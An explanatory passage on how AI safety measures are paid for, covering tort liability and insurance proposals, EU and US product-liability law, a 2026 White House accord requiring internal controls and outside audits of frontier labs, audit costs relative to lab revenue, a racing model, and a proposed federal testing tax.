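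In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, and that developers be required to carry insurance. If insurers charged riskier labs more, those labs would pay each year for a danger that may be far off. No insurer could cover a $2 trillion loss, however. American nuclear plants must buy insurance and share a pool of about $16 billion, and the law caps their liability at roughly that amount.

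The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, lets people claim for harm from defective software, including AI, without proving that the maker was careless. It doesn't require insurance. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a bill from September 2025, would let people sue over defective AI products, but it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Labs would bear the liability costs first and pass some on to customers. Chipmakers would pay little, since the defects would be in the models rather than the chips.

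### Audits without a budget

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results, according to Gan. Its text says the steps might later become law. Illinois has already passed a law, SB 315, that requires outside audits.

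Both measures impose safety costs on labs without providing money to cover them. The fees are probably small for a large lab. Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated OpenAI's agents, has a grant of about $35 million a year. An auditor of that size would cost Anthropic 0.05 percent of its annualised revenue. The same expense would use up more than 1 percent of all the money that Safe Superintelligence, which has no sales, had raised by late 2025.

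If an audit delayed a release by a month, Anthropic could lose up to $1.8 billion of revenue a quarter until it caught up, about fifty times the yearly audit fee of $35 million. To avoid such delays, a lab might choose a quick and friendly auditor even when the fee hardly matters. A levy could let someone else choose and pay the auditors. Auditing all six signatories at $35 million each would take about 5 percent of the $4.3 billion from Nvidia.

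In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains as much as before from arriving early. Audits could make safety research more productive, but the labs would then race faster, which would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. Gan's model does not cover how well auditors do their work, so it can't show whether they would catch a dangerous AI system before release.

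The federal proposal closest to a funded safety mandate is the package Senator Mark Warner announced in July 2026. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, the package would create the first federal requirement for access to frontier models before release, along with a new tax. Unless Congress directs the tax revenue to testing, labs would have to pay for both the extra safety work and the tax.
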